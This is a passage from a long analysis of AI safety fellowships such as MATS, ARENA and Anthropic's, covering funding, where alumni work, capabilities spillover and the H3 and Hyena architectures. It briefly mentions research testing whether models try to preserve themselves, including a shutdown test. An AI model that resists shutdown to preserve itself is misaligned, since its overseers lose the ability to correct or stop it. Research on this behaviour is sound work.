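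Computing is expensive even for small models. Around the start of 2024, Bloom estimated that training a dozen sparse autoencoders on GPT-2-small would cost at least $400. He thought his earlier budget of $10,000 a year might need to be two to five times larger. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* (2026) puts the cost of properly testing one change to a sparse autoencoder at $1,000 or more. The test scores are noisy, so each comparison needs many runs. An independent researcher can't easily risk that much money on an idea that may not work.

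Independent researchers can change direction quickly. Bloom spent the first months of his grant on decision transformers and made slower progress than he had expected. After other researchers suggested a change, he asked his two main funders whether he could work on sparse autoencoders in language models instead, and they agreed. An employee whose team depended on the first project might have found it harder to switch projects.

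Independent researchers can also build tools for others to use. Karvonen helped lead SAEBench, a free set of tests for sparse autoencoders, with more than ten collaborators. The researcher who complained about the cost of testing was using SAEBench. Bloom's SAE Lens is another such tool, and the Long-Term Future Fund paid Bryce Meyer $50,000 to improve free interpretability software. Such tools take months of work and may earn their makers less credit than a paper, so grants are a sensible way to fund them.

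It is more doubtful that independent researchers made discoveries the labs would have missed. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, by Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, showed that sparse autoencoders could find recognizable concepts inside language models, and MATS counts 1,062 citations of it. Anthropic published similar research at around the same time, and Zhang considered the two efforts together among the most meaningful advances in interpretability in 2023. But a senior figure in AI safety who didn't work at Anthropic told him that the company's version was much more valuable, because only its evidence was strong enough for others to build on. Zhang found this plausible but said he lacked the expertise to judge. Many researchers found the independent paper worth citing, which counts against the claim that others could build only on Anthropic's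 version. Still, the field might have moved just as quickly without the independent paper, since Anthropic was already using the method.

### More fellows, and new funders

Kairos and Constellation, two organizations that run AI safety programs, wrote in spring 2026 that about 20 research fellowships would produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows that year. They cited their experience running programs and hiring, and conversations with about 30 senior leaders, but didn't list the fellowships or explain how they reached the total.

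The estimate implies an average of 100 to 125 fellows per program. MATS added about 185 people between the end of 2025 and autumn 2026, so the estimate is plausible only if the typical fellowship is more than half the size of MATS, or if a few part-time programs are very large. The estimate also includes policy research and probably counts people twice if they attend two programs in a year, so the number of new interpretability researchers must be far smaller.

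Kairos and Constellation also had a reason to stress the figure. They were advertising a residency for managers, organizers and other generalists, and arguing that the field trains too few of them compared with researchers. Still, they found that research openings often attract dozens of qualified applicants while many other openings attract five or fewer, which matches what fellows reported in 2024.

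They estimate that the whole field has only a few thousand researchers. If it has 3,000, Kidd's growth rate of 25% a year would add about 750 a year, roughly a third of the expected number of fellows. Some of the other fellows will return to a degree or already have an employer, but many will probably have to find a grant, take another fellowship or leave the field.

The Long-Term Future Fund, which paid for most of the grants described here, is closing. Its managers announced in August 2026 that they were stepping back, in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, explained that other grantmakers had set up large programs, that the managers had other valuable work to do, and that some of the grants he liked best, including some to individuals, were legally complicated for the fund's parent charity. By spring 2024, the fund had already become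 stricter about interpretability grants because it thought researchers in that area could more easily find money and jobs elsewhere.

Independent researchers can apply at any time to the Transformative AI Fund, the successor to the Long-Term Future Fund. Grants are typically between $10,000 and $150,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*. Most of the old fund's remaining money will go through Lightcone Commons, a new platform where several donors fund projects together. Lightcone Commons expects to give away $15 million to $25 million in its first round, about three to five times what the Long-Term Future Fund paid out in the 11 months to March 2024.

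There may therefore be more money for independent research than when Cunningham and Chughtai applied, though individuals will have to compete with organizations for it. EA Funds warns that applicants who can't get funding in time may choose a PhD or a secure job instead, so the speed of grant decisions will matter too. More grants could let alumni work independently for longer, but they won't create enough permanent research jobs unless some of the money goes to organizations that hire.

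## Did the programs mainly supply staff to AI companies?

Donors funded MATS, and several of its best-known alumni now work for Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Critics object that charities are training staff for companies that could easily afford to train their own. Company employees also serve as mentors, so they influence what fellows study. When a company hires a good researcher, universities, nonprofits and government institutes lose someone who might have examined the company's models from outside.

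Some alumni have joined AI companies, but a few examples can't show that supplying staff to companies was the programs' main effect. Bilal Chughtai left Apollo Research, which tests companies' models, and Josh Engels left a PhD at MIT, both for Google DeepMind. Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind employee, runs the best-known interpretability stream at MATS. MATS is among the biggest grantees of a Coefficient Giving team that gave away more than $150 million in 2025, according to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), a post by one of the team's grantmakers. That total also covers university groups, career advice and conferences.

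### Did most alumni join companies?

The published counts don't support the claim that the programs mainly supplied staff to AI companies. In August 2025, Nanda counted seven former fellows doing interpretability at frontier labs, out of roughly 42 who had finished. Labs would have to employ another 15 in other roles to account for a majority. That is possible, since he left out anyone doing other safety work at a lab, but two of the rest were leading teams at AISI and several others had government or regulatory roles.

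Of the 18 people who answered MATS's follow-up on its spring 2024 extension, only one had joined a frontier lab. Mentors had been more hopeful about the winter cohort this group came from, but halfway through that program they still judged that fewer than half of the fellows (23 of 56, or 41%) could probably get an offer from a lab's safety team within a year if they wanted one, according to Rocket and colleagues.

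Anthropic's fellowship would be expected to send the highest share of its alumni to AI companies, and Anthropic puts that share at a little over 35%. The 2025 MATS survey is the exception, but its employment figures aren't reliable.

In the spring 2024 group, independent researchers and PhD students each outnumbered employees of frontier labs, so labs weren't even the most common destination. They may be now, because labs have grown and some alumni took years to reach them. Anthropic may well be the largest employer of people from these programs if its own fellows count. Nobody has published the headcounts needed to confirm this.

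It also matters which part of a company alumni join. According to an outside count of nine fellowships, about 4.5% of all fellows worked at frontier labs in jobs outside the safety teams. If the total share of alumni at labs is much higher than that, most of them must be on safety teams. Defenders of the programs can say that this is the purpose of the training, while critics can reply that safety researchers are still useful to the company as a whole. One commenter on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers, suggested that companies support safety work partly to attract talent and look responsible to regulators. A company can get both benefits even if the research is excellent.

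### Does interpretability train people for engineering jobs?

A LessWrong post from October 2024, *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*, started an argument about why so many people study interpretability. The post was mainly about whether companies can use interpretability findings to build better models. It also criticized many training programs for preparing people for well-paid, prestigious jobs, which it called a flawed proxy for reducing the danger from AI.

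A commenter proposed a different explanation, that interpretability prepares people for ordinary machine learning engineering better than any other kind of alignment research, so they can build career capital for very well-paid jobs while working on safety. The commenter was confident that a "non-trivial fraction" of young alignment researchers chose it partly for that reason. The commenter also said that Anthropic and Google DeepMind like to sponsor interpretability streams and junior positions because these fit the way they already hire, since the companies know how to judge the work and expect the recruits to be more likely to move into capabilities work later.

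Another commenter found it plausible that people study interpretability to gain skills and then move to something better paid, but much less clear that companies support the training for that purpose. This commenter doubted that Google DeepMind backed Nanda's stream to find capabilities staff, and was certain that it didn't fund the stream directly. The commenter found the motive more plausible for junior and internship hiring on Anthropic's interpretability team.

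The first commenter then conceded that Nanda seemed to have unusual freedom, which made his stream a weaker example. But the commenter still thought Google DeepMind would be less happy about employees spending time on mentoring if the fellows' papers didn't impress machine learning researchers or demonstrate engineering ability. The two also disagreed about how much freedom the company's staff generally have. Neither cited a hiring record or an internal document, so the exchange shows only what two well-informed people suspected about the companies' motives.

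The claim about skills is easier to check, and the evidence is mixed. Frontier labs wanted engineering experience that many fellows feared they lacked. One interpretability researcher wrote that they had learned "don't fool yourself" and how to produce an informative graph quickly from working in the field, but little about training or fine-tuning language models or writing fast code for large experiments. The researcher cautioned that this was only one person's experience. Interpretability therefore looks like better preparation for research jobs than for engineering ones, though almost any employer in machine learning will respect a paper at a leading conference.

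Other commenters pointed to simpler reasons for interpretability's popularity: it offers clear projects and quick feedback, and it seems less strange to academics than most alignment research. The post's author agreed that this could easily be a main cause. People who already like engineering may also choose interpretability because it suits them, in which case the field attracts engineers more than it creates them.

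### Should fellows aim for labs?

MATS had faced this question earlier in 2024, after its winter fellows named Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as the three organizations that most interested them for a careers event. In a comment on the review by Rocket and colleagues, Akash, who worked in AI policy, suspected that most fellows could do more good elsewhere. He suggested the British and American government institutes, new organizations, or METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do.

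Ryan Kidd of MATS answered that fellows wanted to continue the research they had started, and that labs had some of the best teams working on it. About 44% of the cohort worked on interpretability and another 17% on oversight or control. Only 18% worked on evaluations or demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, the main subjects at AISI and METR. Kidd added that alumni who tried to start organizations were having trouble raising money.

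Akash replied that MATS chooses its mentors and fellows, so it can't treat their interests as outside its control. ERA, another fellowship, was giving two thirds of its places to governance and technical governance. He asked whether training people for the labs was the most useful thing MATS could do.

MATS concentrated heavily on technical work partly by choice and partly because it had trouble finding other mentors. Kidd said that MATS had approached seven governance and strategy researchers for summer 2023, and only one was interested. It later contacted 25 more people and heard from seven who might be willing. MATS had four governance mentors confirmed for summer 2024.

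Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind and called himself "obviously pretty biased", defended the labs. He thought it extremely important that whichever company first builds human-level AI has a world-class alignment team. He also argued that some research needs direct access to frontier models, and that new researchers learn technical skills, especially engineering, faster at a lab because they have many strong colleagues. He limited this defence to alignment and similar teams, and agreed that sending fellows to capabilities teams would be bad.

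His argument about access has become weaker for interpretability because open models are enough for much of the research, including his own team's investigation of the shutdown test. They are not enough for work on a company's own products. His argument about skills is stronger, but outside organizations gain nothing from the training if researchers learn engineering at a lab and then stay there.

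Akash's best point was that donors have less reason to help labs recruit than to help a government institute, because labs are popular and pay salaries the institute can't match. Anthropic has since strengthened this point by paying its own fellows about three times the MATS stipend. Kidd answered that MATS helps labs hire people who are more experienced and more committed to safety than they would otherwise find.

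To support this, he cited mentors' ratings of how strongly fellows were motivated to reduce AI risk. The median was 8 out of 10, and 85% of fellows scored at least 6. A score of 5 meant that a fellow was partly motivated but might switch focus if the work became too inconvenient.

Another commenter found this unconvincing because many of the mentors had chosen to work at labs. Kidd then found that mentors at labs gave an average rating of 7.3, while other mentors gave 8.0. Of the fellows who scored 5 or lower, 63% had a lab mentor, compared with 27% of those who scored higher. Kidd thought lab mentors were probably stricter judges and had more fellows with low commitment. The commenter considered the second explanation much more likely.

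The numbers are too small to settle the question. If the ratings covered the same 56 fellows as the mentors' career forecasts, only about eight people scored 5 or lower, and about five of them had a lab mentor. The same percentages imply that roughly a third of all fellows had a lab mentor.

### Who chooses what fellows study?

A third is enough to give lab employees considerable influence over the program, but not control of it. MATS's executive team decides which mentors to accept, and after the winter program it planned to reduce the share of mechanistic interpretability even though labs were hiring in the field.

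When choosing mentors, the MATS team considers, among other things, how much difference the program would make to them. Rocket and colleagues explain that MATS may add little for someone who already has good access to students or an effective hiring system. Large companies would seem to have such a system, yet AI labs remain prominent among the mentors' employers. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI first, then eight others, including AISI, the policy institute RAND, and Redwood, but it doesn't give the number of mentors from each.

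In 2024, the number of fellows MATS could take also depended partly on how enthusiastic funders were about the mentors. Mentors have had less control over who gets in since summer 2026, when MATS replaced separate reviews by each stream with a central review of applications, according to *Where do MATS alumni go?*. Mentors still decide what the people in their streams work on.

A company team's influence is easiest to see when the team changes its mind. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* called on researchers in industry and academia who shared the team's goals to adopt its new approach. Nanda's stream has changed in the same way, so a few people at one company have altered what many newcomers learn. They gave scientific reasons, and a well-known professor can have the same effect on students, but a newcomer who wants to reverse-engineer a whole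 network now has a harder time finding a mentor.

A critic of MATS argued that a program that trains people for the current field's needs will tend to reproduce that field. If 10,000 people worked on mechanistic interpretability and ten worked on the theory of how intelligent agents behave, the critic suggested, employers would mostly ask for more interpretability researchers, whichever kind of work was more important. MATS's interviews with employers have the same limitation, because they can't include organizations that don't exist yet.

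Companies give staff time in return when they let employees mentor for MATS, and most of the fellows will go elsewhere. Among all mentors that winter, 95% said that taking another fellow would have slowed their own projects. Many also found that MATS advanced their research less than they had expected.

### What would they have done otherwise?

MATS supplied a company with a new employee only if that person wouldn't have joined anyway. At the start of the winter 2023-24 program, MATS asked fellows what they would most likely have done that season without it. About 24% said they would have done alignment research alone, and 21% said they would have worked at a technology company on something other than alignment. Another 13% expected to do alignment research with a mentor, and 13% expected to take classes.

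About one in five participants expected to be at a technology company in any case, although the category includes ordinary software firms. One person expected to take a research engineering job at an AI lab, but added that this "may not have been realistic". The question covered a single winter and the whole cohort, not just interpretability fellows, so it can't show where those fellows would have been two years later.

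The programs were also only one of several influences on many alumni's careers. Gabriel Wu, one of the few REMIX participants whose later job is public, attended as a Harvard student and now works on alignment at OpenAI. According to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, he later applied for an internship at Redwood, directed Harvard's AI safety student group and worked with the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. Wu gives much of the credit to members of the student group, who urged him to apply for things and made him more likely to attend REMIX. It is impossible to say whether OpenAI would have hired him without REMIX.

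In 2023, Coefficient Giving surveyed 329 people who were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, and asked each for the four biggest influences on their career. Six named MATS, seven named REMIX or Redwood's earlier bootcamp, 82 named a university group, and 66 named 80,000 Hours. The survey mostly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, when MATS had barely started, so a larger share would probably name it now. The results still suggest that many early participants wanted to work on AI safety before a program accepted them.

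If a lab has ten openings and plenty of good applicants, a training program may change whom it hires without adding to its staff. Kidd argued in 2024 that a stronger pool of applicants leads labs to hire more people overall. But some of the larger organizations that MATS interviewed in late 2025 lacked permission to add positions, so better training would mainly have improved their choice of candidates.

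### Do safety staff change what a company does?

Arthur Conmy helped add probes to Gemini, so alumni have changed at least one product. OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team and another safety team. Safety staff can therefore improve what a company sells, but they depend on its executives for their jobs and computing power. Neither case shows whether they can stop a company from training or releasing a model they consider dangerous. Doing so would be the best evidence that placing people at AI companies makes the world safer.

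The commenter who questioned the mentors' ratings also doubted that lab employees could fairly judge whether their work does harm, since their jobs depend on not believing that it does. Staff at AISI have less of that problem, but government testers see only what a company agrees to show them, so some people want strong safety researchers at both AISI and the labs. On that view, the objection to the programs is that labs hire too many of these researchers.

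Whether too many alumni join AI companies depends partly on how one expects the alignment problem to be solved. In an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast around the start of 2026, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Kidd described the field's main strategy as building an AI system that speeds up alignment research more than capabilities research, then having it do much of the remaining work. If this strategy is right, people with the earliest access to the newest models will be especially valuable, and most of them will be at labs.

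Kidd acknowledged that a strong camp expects the strategy to fail, because any AI good enough to help would already be dangerous. People in that camp have much less reason to want fellows at labs. Kidd compared MATS to an index fund because it invests a little in many approaches, since nobody knows which will succeed. This is a reasonable defence of sending some alumni to labs, but index funds also put the most money into whatever is already largest.

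### Newer criticism, and the funder's view

In a late 2025 comment on Kidd's post about founders, a critic argued that MATS has a strong incentive to train people for companies that want machine learning researchers, because those companies have the most money and their jobs attract the most applicants. The critic also claimed that half the participants at the end of a recent program couldn't really explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival.

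Kidd thought the claim about half the participants was wrong. He agreed that more and more mentors cared mainly about the ability to carry out research, usually in machine learning, and less about knowledge of safety strategy, but he considered this a strength. A person who had attended in both summer 2023 and summer 2025 gave a more moderate account, in which some fellows in the later group seemed never to have thought much about the risk but most were very concerned.

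MATS's acceptance rate also fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025. Kidd took this as a sign of rising standards. The critic replied that the rate would also fall if more people applied because they wanted lucrative careers. Both could be happening, and the acceptance rate alone isn't enough to tell.

MATS's funder doesn't appear to see lab hiring as the best result. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, written by one of its grantmakers, argues that many of the people who only just get hired by large safety organizations, including Anthropic's safety teams, would do more good by starting or joining organizations that bring others into the field. That would be an odd position for someone whose aim was to staff Anthropic, but it also favors the kind of organization her own team funds.

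Buck Shlegeris, who announced REMIX and is now Redwood's chief executive, told her that MATS had contributed to a huge amount of safety research he was glad to have. He didn't distinguish research at companies from research elsewhere.

One commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* was more hostile to labs. They hoped that recent recruitment wouldn't produce many new lab employees and said that would be "a plus not a minus". They thought AI safety workers did most good by helping other people understand the situation and very little through research, which implies that even an excellent research placement at a lab would do little good.

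Another commenter expected donors from Anthropic to provide much more money for AI safety soon. If they do, the distinction between charitable and company money will become less clear, because people who got rich at Anthropic will be paying to train researchers whom Anthropic may then hire. Programs that depend on those donors may also find it harder to advise fellows to work anywhere other than Anthropic.

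## Did people trained in interpretability move into capabilities work?

Some people from these programs now do capabilities work. In the outside count of nine fellowships, an estimated 4.5% of fellows, or around 30 of 647, had jobs at frontier labs outside the safety teams. In 2026 someone writing for MATS, apparently Ryan Kidd, estimated that eight alumni were in safety roles for every one in a capabilities role. Neither estimate separates interpretability fellows from the others.

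### What the two estimates count

A ratio of eight to one means that about 11% of alumni who work in safety or capabilities are in capabilities. That is more than twice 4.5%, but both figures could be right. Suppose that out of 100 alumni, 72 work in safety, nine work in capabilities, and 19 do something else, such as ordinary software engineering. The nine are 11% of the 81 people in the two fields, but 9% of the whole group. If half of the nine work at companies that don't train frontier models, about 4.5% of the alumni do capabilities work at frontier labs.

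The two estimates also cover different programs. In the outside count, 218 of the 647 people attended MATS, and many of the others attended policy or journalism fellowships, which rarely lead to a job training models. If all 30 people who work at labs but not on safety teams had come from MATS, which is unlikely, they would be about 14% of its fellows in the dataset.

The 4.5% figure counts fellows at frontier labs who weren't explicitly on a safety team, so it isn't strictly a count of capabilities researchers. The compiler gave it, with that explanation, when a reader asked how many fellows worked at frontier labs and in which roles. It could include a policy adviser at OpenAI, or a safety researcher whose online profile says only "research engineer", and it misses anyone doing capabilities work at a smaller company.

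The MATS ratio comes from a comment on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. The commenter attributed it to data that tracks alumni over time, but gave no headcount and didn't define a capabilities role. It is still probably the better estimate for MATS, because MATS knows its alumni and has no obvious reason to exaggerate how many went into capabilities. If 75% of the 446 people who had taken part by the end of 2025 work in safety, a ratio of eight in safety to one in capabilities would mean that about 42 work in capabilities.

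Another commenter in the same discussion had calculated a much more favorable ratio from the 2024 alumni survey. The results MATS published showed about three people in capabilities for every 100 with a job or internship in safety. A ratio of eight in safety to one in capabilities is 12.5 for every 100, roughly four times as many. This doesn't necessarily mean that many alumni have switched since 2024, because the survey counted only one person in capabilities.

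The only evidence about interpretability alumni specifically comes from individual cases. The best-known alumni, such as Arthur Conmy and Wes Gurnee, went into safety research, but those who work on capabilities are harder to find because they often can't publish. One lab employee in MATS's spring 2024 follow-up wasn't working on safety, but MATS didn't report whether that person had studied interpretability.

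Conmy's later work on post-training Gemini is hard to classify. Post-training can make a model both safer and more useful, so a strict critic might count the job as capabilities work. If one in every eight people whom MATS counts under safety were counted under capabilities instead, the ratio of safety to capabilities would fall from 8:1 to 3.5:1.

### How many capabilities researchers does one safety researcher offset?

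Whether eight to one is good enough depends on how much each person helps or harms. The commenter from MATS estimated how many capabilities researchers a program could produce for each new safety researcher without doing net harm. Their best guess was about 100, although 10 also seemed reasonable to them. In 2023, MATS had estimated 5 to 10.

The table applies four possible values to nine alumni, eight in safety and one in capabilities. The unit is the harm one capabilities researcher does.

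| Capabilities researchers offset by one safety researcher | Offset by all eight | Balance after subtracting the one in capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 800 | +799 |
| 10 | 80 | +79 |
| 1/8 | 1 | 0 |
| 1/10 | 0.8 | −0.2 |

The one person in capabilities hardly matters at either of the commenter's values. But if one capabilities researcher undoes the work of ten safety researchers, as a pessimist might think, the same nine people together do slightly more harm than good.

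Nobody has measured the number in the first column, and informed people disagree widely about it. Measuring it would require comparing a small reduction in the risk of a future catastrophe with the effect of more powerful AI arriving slightly sooner. One participant in the discussion thought most current alignment work was useless, as most work in any field is, though some of it deserved much more investment. On that view, the typical safety researcher offsets very little.

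MATS justified its 2023 estimate by arguing that most capabilities researchers did "pointless stuff like image generation" and that safety had more easy problems left to solve. The first reason is weak when applied to MATS alumni, because someone who has spent months studying the internals of language models is more likely than the median capabilities researcher to join a team that builds them. The second reason was probably stronger in 2023, when fewer people were looking for those easy problems.

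Both of MATS's estimates also compare median researchers, but the total effect depends on the average, which a few people can strongly affect. One commenter argued that, loosely speaking, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew out of earlier efforts to get people to work on catastrophic risks. The commenter thought that if those companies count, such efforts had probably done much more harm than good so far.

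Others replied that anyone who counts the harms this broadly has to count the benefits just as broadly, including the existence of a community that had thought about these risks for years. One of them added that new programs would speed AI up much less than earlier efforts might have, because the industry now attracts so much money and talent on its own. This is a good reason to think that one more capabilities researcher does less harm today than in 2015, but the comparison also depends on how much good a safety researcher does, which the argument doesn't address.

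Another defender of the programs gave a hypothetical example in which there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and MATS adds 500 to each group. The ratio improves from 10:1 to 7:1, even though half the alumni went into capabilities, a share the defender considered very pessimistic. But the number of capabilities researchers also grows by 5%, and a better ratio helps little if the faster progress leaves too little time for safety work. Whether the 500 new safety researchers make up for the faster progress depends on the same unmeasured number.

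A reply to this example argued that some alignment work belongs with capabilities, which would make the eight-to-one ratio too favorable. According to the reply, this work makes today's models reliable enough to sell, which lets companies deploy more powerful ones, but it may not carry over to AI that is much more intelligent than people. The person who made this argument had once believed that such work was mostly harmful, but no longer did.

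### Would they have entered machine learning anyway?

The ratio measures where alumni work, not how MATS affected their careers. If the one person in capabilities would have had the same job without MATS, training her did little harm, and she may be more willing to change course if the dangers become clearer. She may also use what she learned about safety to build better products.

Some critics thought that programs like MATS were pulling people into AI. MATS responded in 2023 that most of its fellows would have worked in AI or machine learning anyway. The median fellow was a graduate student in machine learning, computer science, maths or physics, and only 10% of fellows were undergraduates.

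MATS also tried to discourage people who mainly wanted a career in AI. It advertised mostly through AI safety job boards and online groups, expected applicants to know the material from an introductory safety course, and paid significantly less than an industry internship. One reader thought these precautions had become pointless because everyone already knew that AI was the best field for money or status. MATS agreed that it was very unlikely to be adding to the hype, and had started advertising on Twitter and YouTube. But it kept selecting for concern about AI risk, because easy access to scientists at frontier labs will also attract people who don't share that concern.

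Low pay can't do the same job at Anthropic's fellowship, which pays far more.

The defence that these people would have entered machine learning anyway is plausible but incomplete, because some machine learning work, such as fraud detection and medical imaging, has little to do with frontier models. If a physicist would have worked on fraud detection but instead helps to train the next Gemini after a fellowship, the program has added a capabilities researcher.

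MATS reported that by the winter of 2023-24, 48% of its fellows were studying for a degree of any kind, so the typical fellow was no longer clearly a graduate student. About a fifth thought they might have been at a technology company without MATS, so the program probably drew some people away from industry. But others expected to do alignment research anyway, so not all the alumni MATS counts under safety can be treated as a gain that offsets those in capabilities.

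MATS also wrote in 2023 that it was very unlikely to be producing even one to five capabilities researchers per cohort. The later ratio suggests that it was producing around five per program, if about 42 alumni from the eight programs to the end of 2025 work in capabilities. However, the later cohorts were larger than those MATS had in mind. By MATS's own estimate of a safety researcher's value, the program would still have done far more good than harm.

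Testing the defence would require knowing how often similar people go into capabilities work without MATS. As with PhD places, the best comparison is with applicants whom MATS narrowly rejected. A researcher could look up both groups two or three years later and classify their jobs using a written definition of capabilities work, without knowing who had been accepted. If 10% of fellows and 20% of rejected applicants were in capabilities, MATS would appear to be steering people away from it. The opposite result would be strong evidence against the defence.

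Such a study is feasible for MATS as a whole. Reliably distinguishing a rate of 10% from one of 20% would take about 200 people in each group, or roughly two cohorts of the size MATS had in summer 2025. A study of interpretability fellows alone would need several years of cohorts. Some rejected applicants will have joined another fellowship, which would hide part of the program's effect. An evaluation specialist who examined 17 AI safety talent programs in 2026, including MATS, ARENA and Anthropic's fellowship, found that none had published outcomes for the people it turned down.

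### The ARENA prediction

In a discussion of ARENA after its second round, a critic said its alumni might find it easier than most to move into capabilities engineering because the program concentrates on coding. The critic said AI safety jobs were scarce, unstable and less well paid, so people who had just learned the right skills might apply for capabilities jobs even if they would rather not. What participants did in their first year also wouldn't show what they would be doing two or three years later, according to the critic, who did think ARENA was choosing people who cared about safety.

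A defender of the program responded by citing its first round, which had only five full-time participants. About a year later, all five had done something the defender found promising. Between them, they had joined MATS streams, interned at CHAI, worked on interpretability at the nonprofit EleutherAI and had a trial at Leap Labs, among other things. The defender also thought that bootcamps give people friends and motivation in alignment, and that these affect later choices, as skills do. After Redwood's earlier bootcamp, the defender had quit a job to work on alignment full-time.

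The defender then said they would change their position if a check a year later found a "nontrivial fraction" of participants from the first two rounds working in capabilities, but they did not think this was at all likely.

That year ended long ago, but no one seems to have published a follow-up on those participants. ARENA has released reports on its results, but they cover how a new group feels at the end of a course, so they don't show what earlier groups did later. At least one participant from the first round, Joseph Bloom, still works on safety, at AISI.

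Five good outcomes were weak evidence, because even if one in nine ARENA participants went into capabilities, as in the MATS ratio, a group of five would include none of them more than half the time. The defender also predicted only that at least a few people from such programs would end up in capabilities, and never said what percentage would count as nontrivial. Someone could check, since the participants' names and employers are probably easy to find, but the defender and the critic might then disagree about whether 10% was a lot.

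### Were some fellowship projects capabilities work?

A fellow can also do capabilities work during the program. In August 2025, an Anthropic employee encouraged people to apply for the company's fellowship and praised the fellows' research. A reader objected that two papers from the latest round weren't about AI safety, and advised applicants to check that they wouldn't be put on a similar project.

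One of the papers was *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, which found that models sometimes do worse on a problem when they reason longer. It includes a test of whether a model tries to preserve itself, but the critic thought most of the paper had nothing to do with safety.

The critic was more worried about *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. Developers often train a model on answers that people have labeled as right or wrong. The paper introduced a way to produce these labels without people, by looking for a set of answers that predict one another well. Its abstract advertised that the method could improve the training of frontier models. The critic thought this was among the most capability-enhancing subjects a fellow could choose.

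The paper also reported results on truthfulness, helpfulness and harmlessness, but the critic didn't think these made it safety research. The truthfulness test asks questions that many people get wrong, so a model can do better just by knowing more. The test for helpfulness and harmlessness consists almost entirely of innocent requests, such as designing a sudoku puzzle. The critic also didn't accept that the method helps people supervise AI systems more able than themselves, because a set of answers can be consistent and still reflect bad values.

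Another participant explained how the method might help with supervision after all. On hard tasks, people can't get reliable labels, and a model trained on unreliable ones may learn to exploit the errors in them. A method that needs no labels could avoid this, provided the model's most natural way of answering consistently is also honest and harmless. The participant called that assumption sketchy but found the overall argument fairly plausible.

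The main reply to the critic accepted that about one in six projects might have a result that wasn't primarily about safety, and that another one in six might serve both safety and capabilities. Its writer considered this a good ratio, because research often turns into something other than what researchers planned, and fellows who had spent months on a project shouldn't have to hide the results. The writer also thought that investment in capabilities was about 30 times investment in safety, so a little help from fellows would make almost no difference to capabilities.

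The critic still thought it misleading to advertise a safety program if one project in six was about something else. An applicant might have to choose between refusing a mentor's project and doing work she disagreed with. The critic's case is stronger for the paper on labels than for the one on long reasoning, which mostly documents a weakness. But even the paper on labels is hard to classify as purely capabilities work, since the same method might help people supervise a model and help a company train a better one.

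The discussion then turned to motives. One side compared safety researchers at AI companies to scientists paid by tobacco companies to study cigarette safety, and argued that financial incentives can bias people without their noticing. The other side knew some of the authors and was confident that they sincerely cared about safety. Whatever the authors' motives, showing that the papers made AI more capable would take evidence that a developer had used the method and got a better model.

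A former MATS participant said several projects there had also been "just capabilities". They were sure the share was below one in six and thought it might be as low as one in 50, but they had no count and didn't know whether those projects had led to publications. They warned that counting papers is a poor measure because a few papers have most of the influence.

The one-in-six figure is too rough to apply to Anthropic's fellowship today. It seems to describe a single round with about six papers, so reclassifying one paper would change the share by 17 percentage points. Anthropic now reports that over 65% of its fellows have published work from the program. An outsider could classify those papers, but not the projects of fellows who published nothing.

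Neither of the disputed papers was about interpretability.

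## Did interpretability research itself help make AI more capable?

Alumni can help make AI more capable without taking capabilities jobs, because engineers at any company can read the papers that alumni publish. Engineers might use a finding to design or train networks better. Interpretability research might also give many engineers a clearer general idea of what happens inside networks, and so improve their decisions in ways nobody would trace back to the research.

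People who worry about the first possibility usually cite H3 and Hyena, two language model designs that academic researchers published in December 2022 and February 2023.

### Two designs and the puzzles behind them

Transformers use attention to compare each word with every earlier word. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons, so long documents require a lot of computation. Researchers had already built layers whose computation grows only slightly faster than the length of the text, but models that used them were worse at language.

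Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used two puzzles to try to find out what the layers that need less compute couldn't do. In the induction head test, a model reads a random string of symbols that contains a special marker. When the marker appears again at the end, the model has to give the symbol that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model has to remember several pairs, so after "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a" the right answer is 2. Anthropic had argued in 2022 that skills like these account for most of a transformer's ability to learn from its prompt.

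Small models with two attention layers scored 100% on both puzzles. The better of two older attention-free designs scored 36% on the first and 86% on the second. Fu and colleagues concluded that these designs were bad at recalling what came after a particular symbol and at comparing symbols in different places. They built the H3 layer to do both. One part stores recent symbols, another can keep a symbol for the rest of the text, and the layer compares symbols by multiplying signals together. H3 scored 100% on the first puzzle and 99.8% on the second.

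H3 also predicted real text better than the older designs did. Fu and colleagues measured perplexity, which is roughly how poorly a model predicts each next word, so lower is better. On a collection of web pages, H3 scored 21.0, compared with 24.0 for the better of the older designs and 20.6 for a transformer of similar size. A hybrid of H3 with two attention layers beat the transformer with a score of 19.6, but one of the older designs scored 19.8 when it also had two attention layers. So once a model had some attention, the layer inspired by interpretability lowered perplexity by only about 0.2 points.

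In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) built on H3 and removed attention. They made the recall puzzle harder by using more symbols and much longer strings, added puzzles such as counting and arithmetic, and used the scores to choose between versions of their layer. Hyena gave the right answer 97% of the time on strings of 131,000 symbols. None of the four other attention-free designs got above 3%, and H3 got 0.6%.

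On ordinary text, a Hyena model with 355 million parameters almost matched a transformer of the same size while using about 18% less computation, which Poli and colleagues rounded to 20%. Despite doing less arithmetic, Hyena ran slower than a well-optimized transformer at the text length used in training, about 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words). It became faster somewhere between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens.

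### How much did interpretability contribute?

Interpretability research gave both teams a reason to think these puzzles mattered. But they adapted their layers from earlier work on sequence models and signal processing, and the fast code that made the layers practical didn't come from interpretability either. Fu and colleagues took the recall puzzle from a 2016 paper about memory in neural networks, which predates the research on induction heads. Another team might have designed something like H3 from that puzzle alone.

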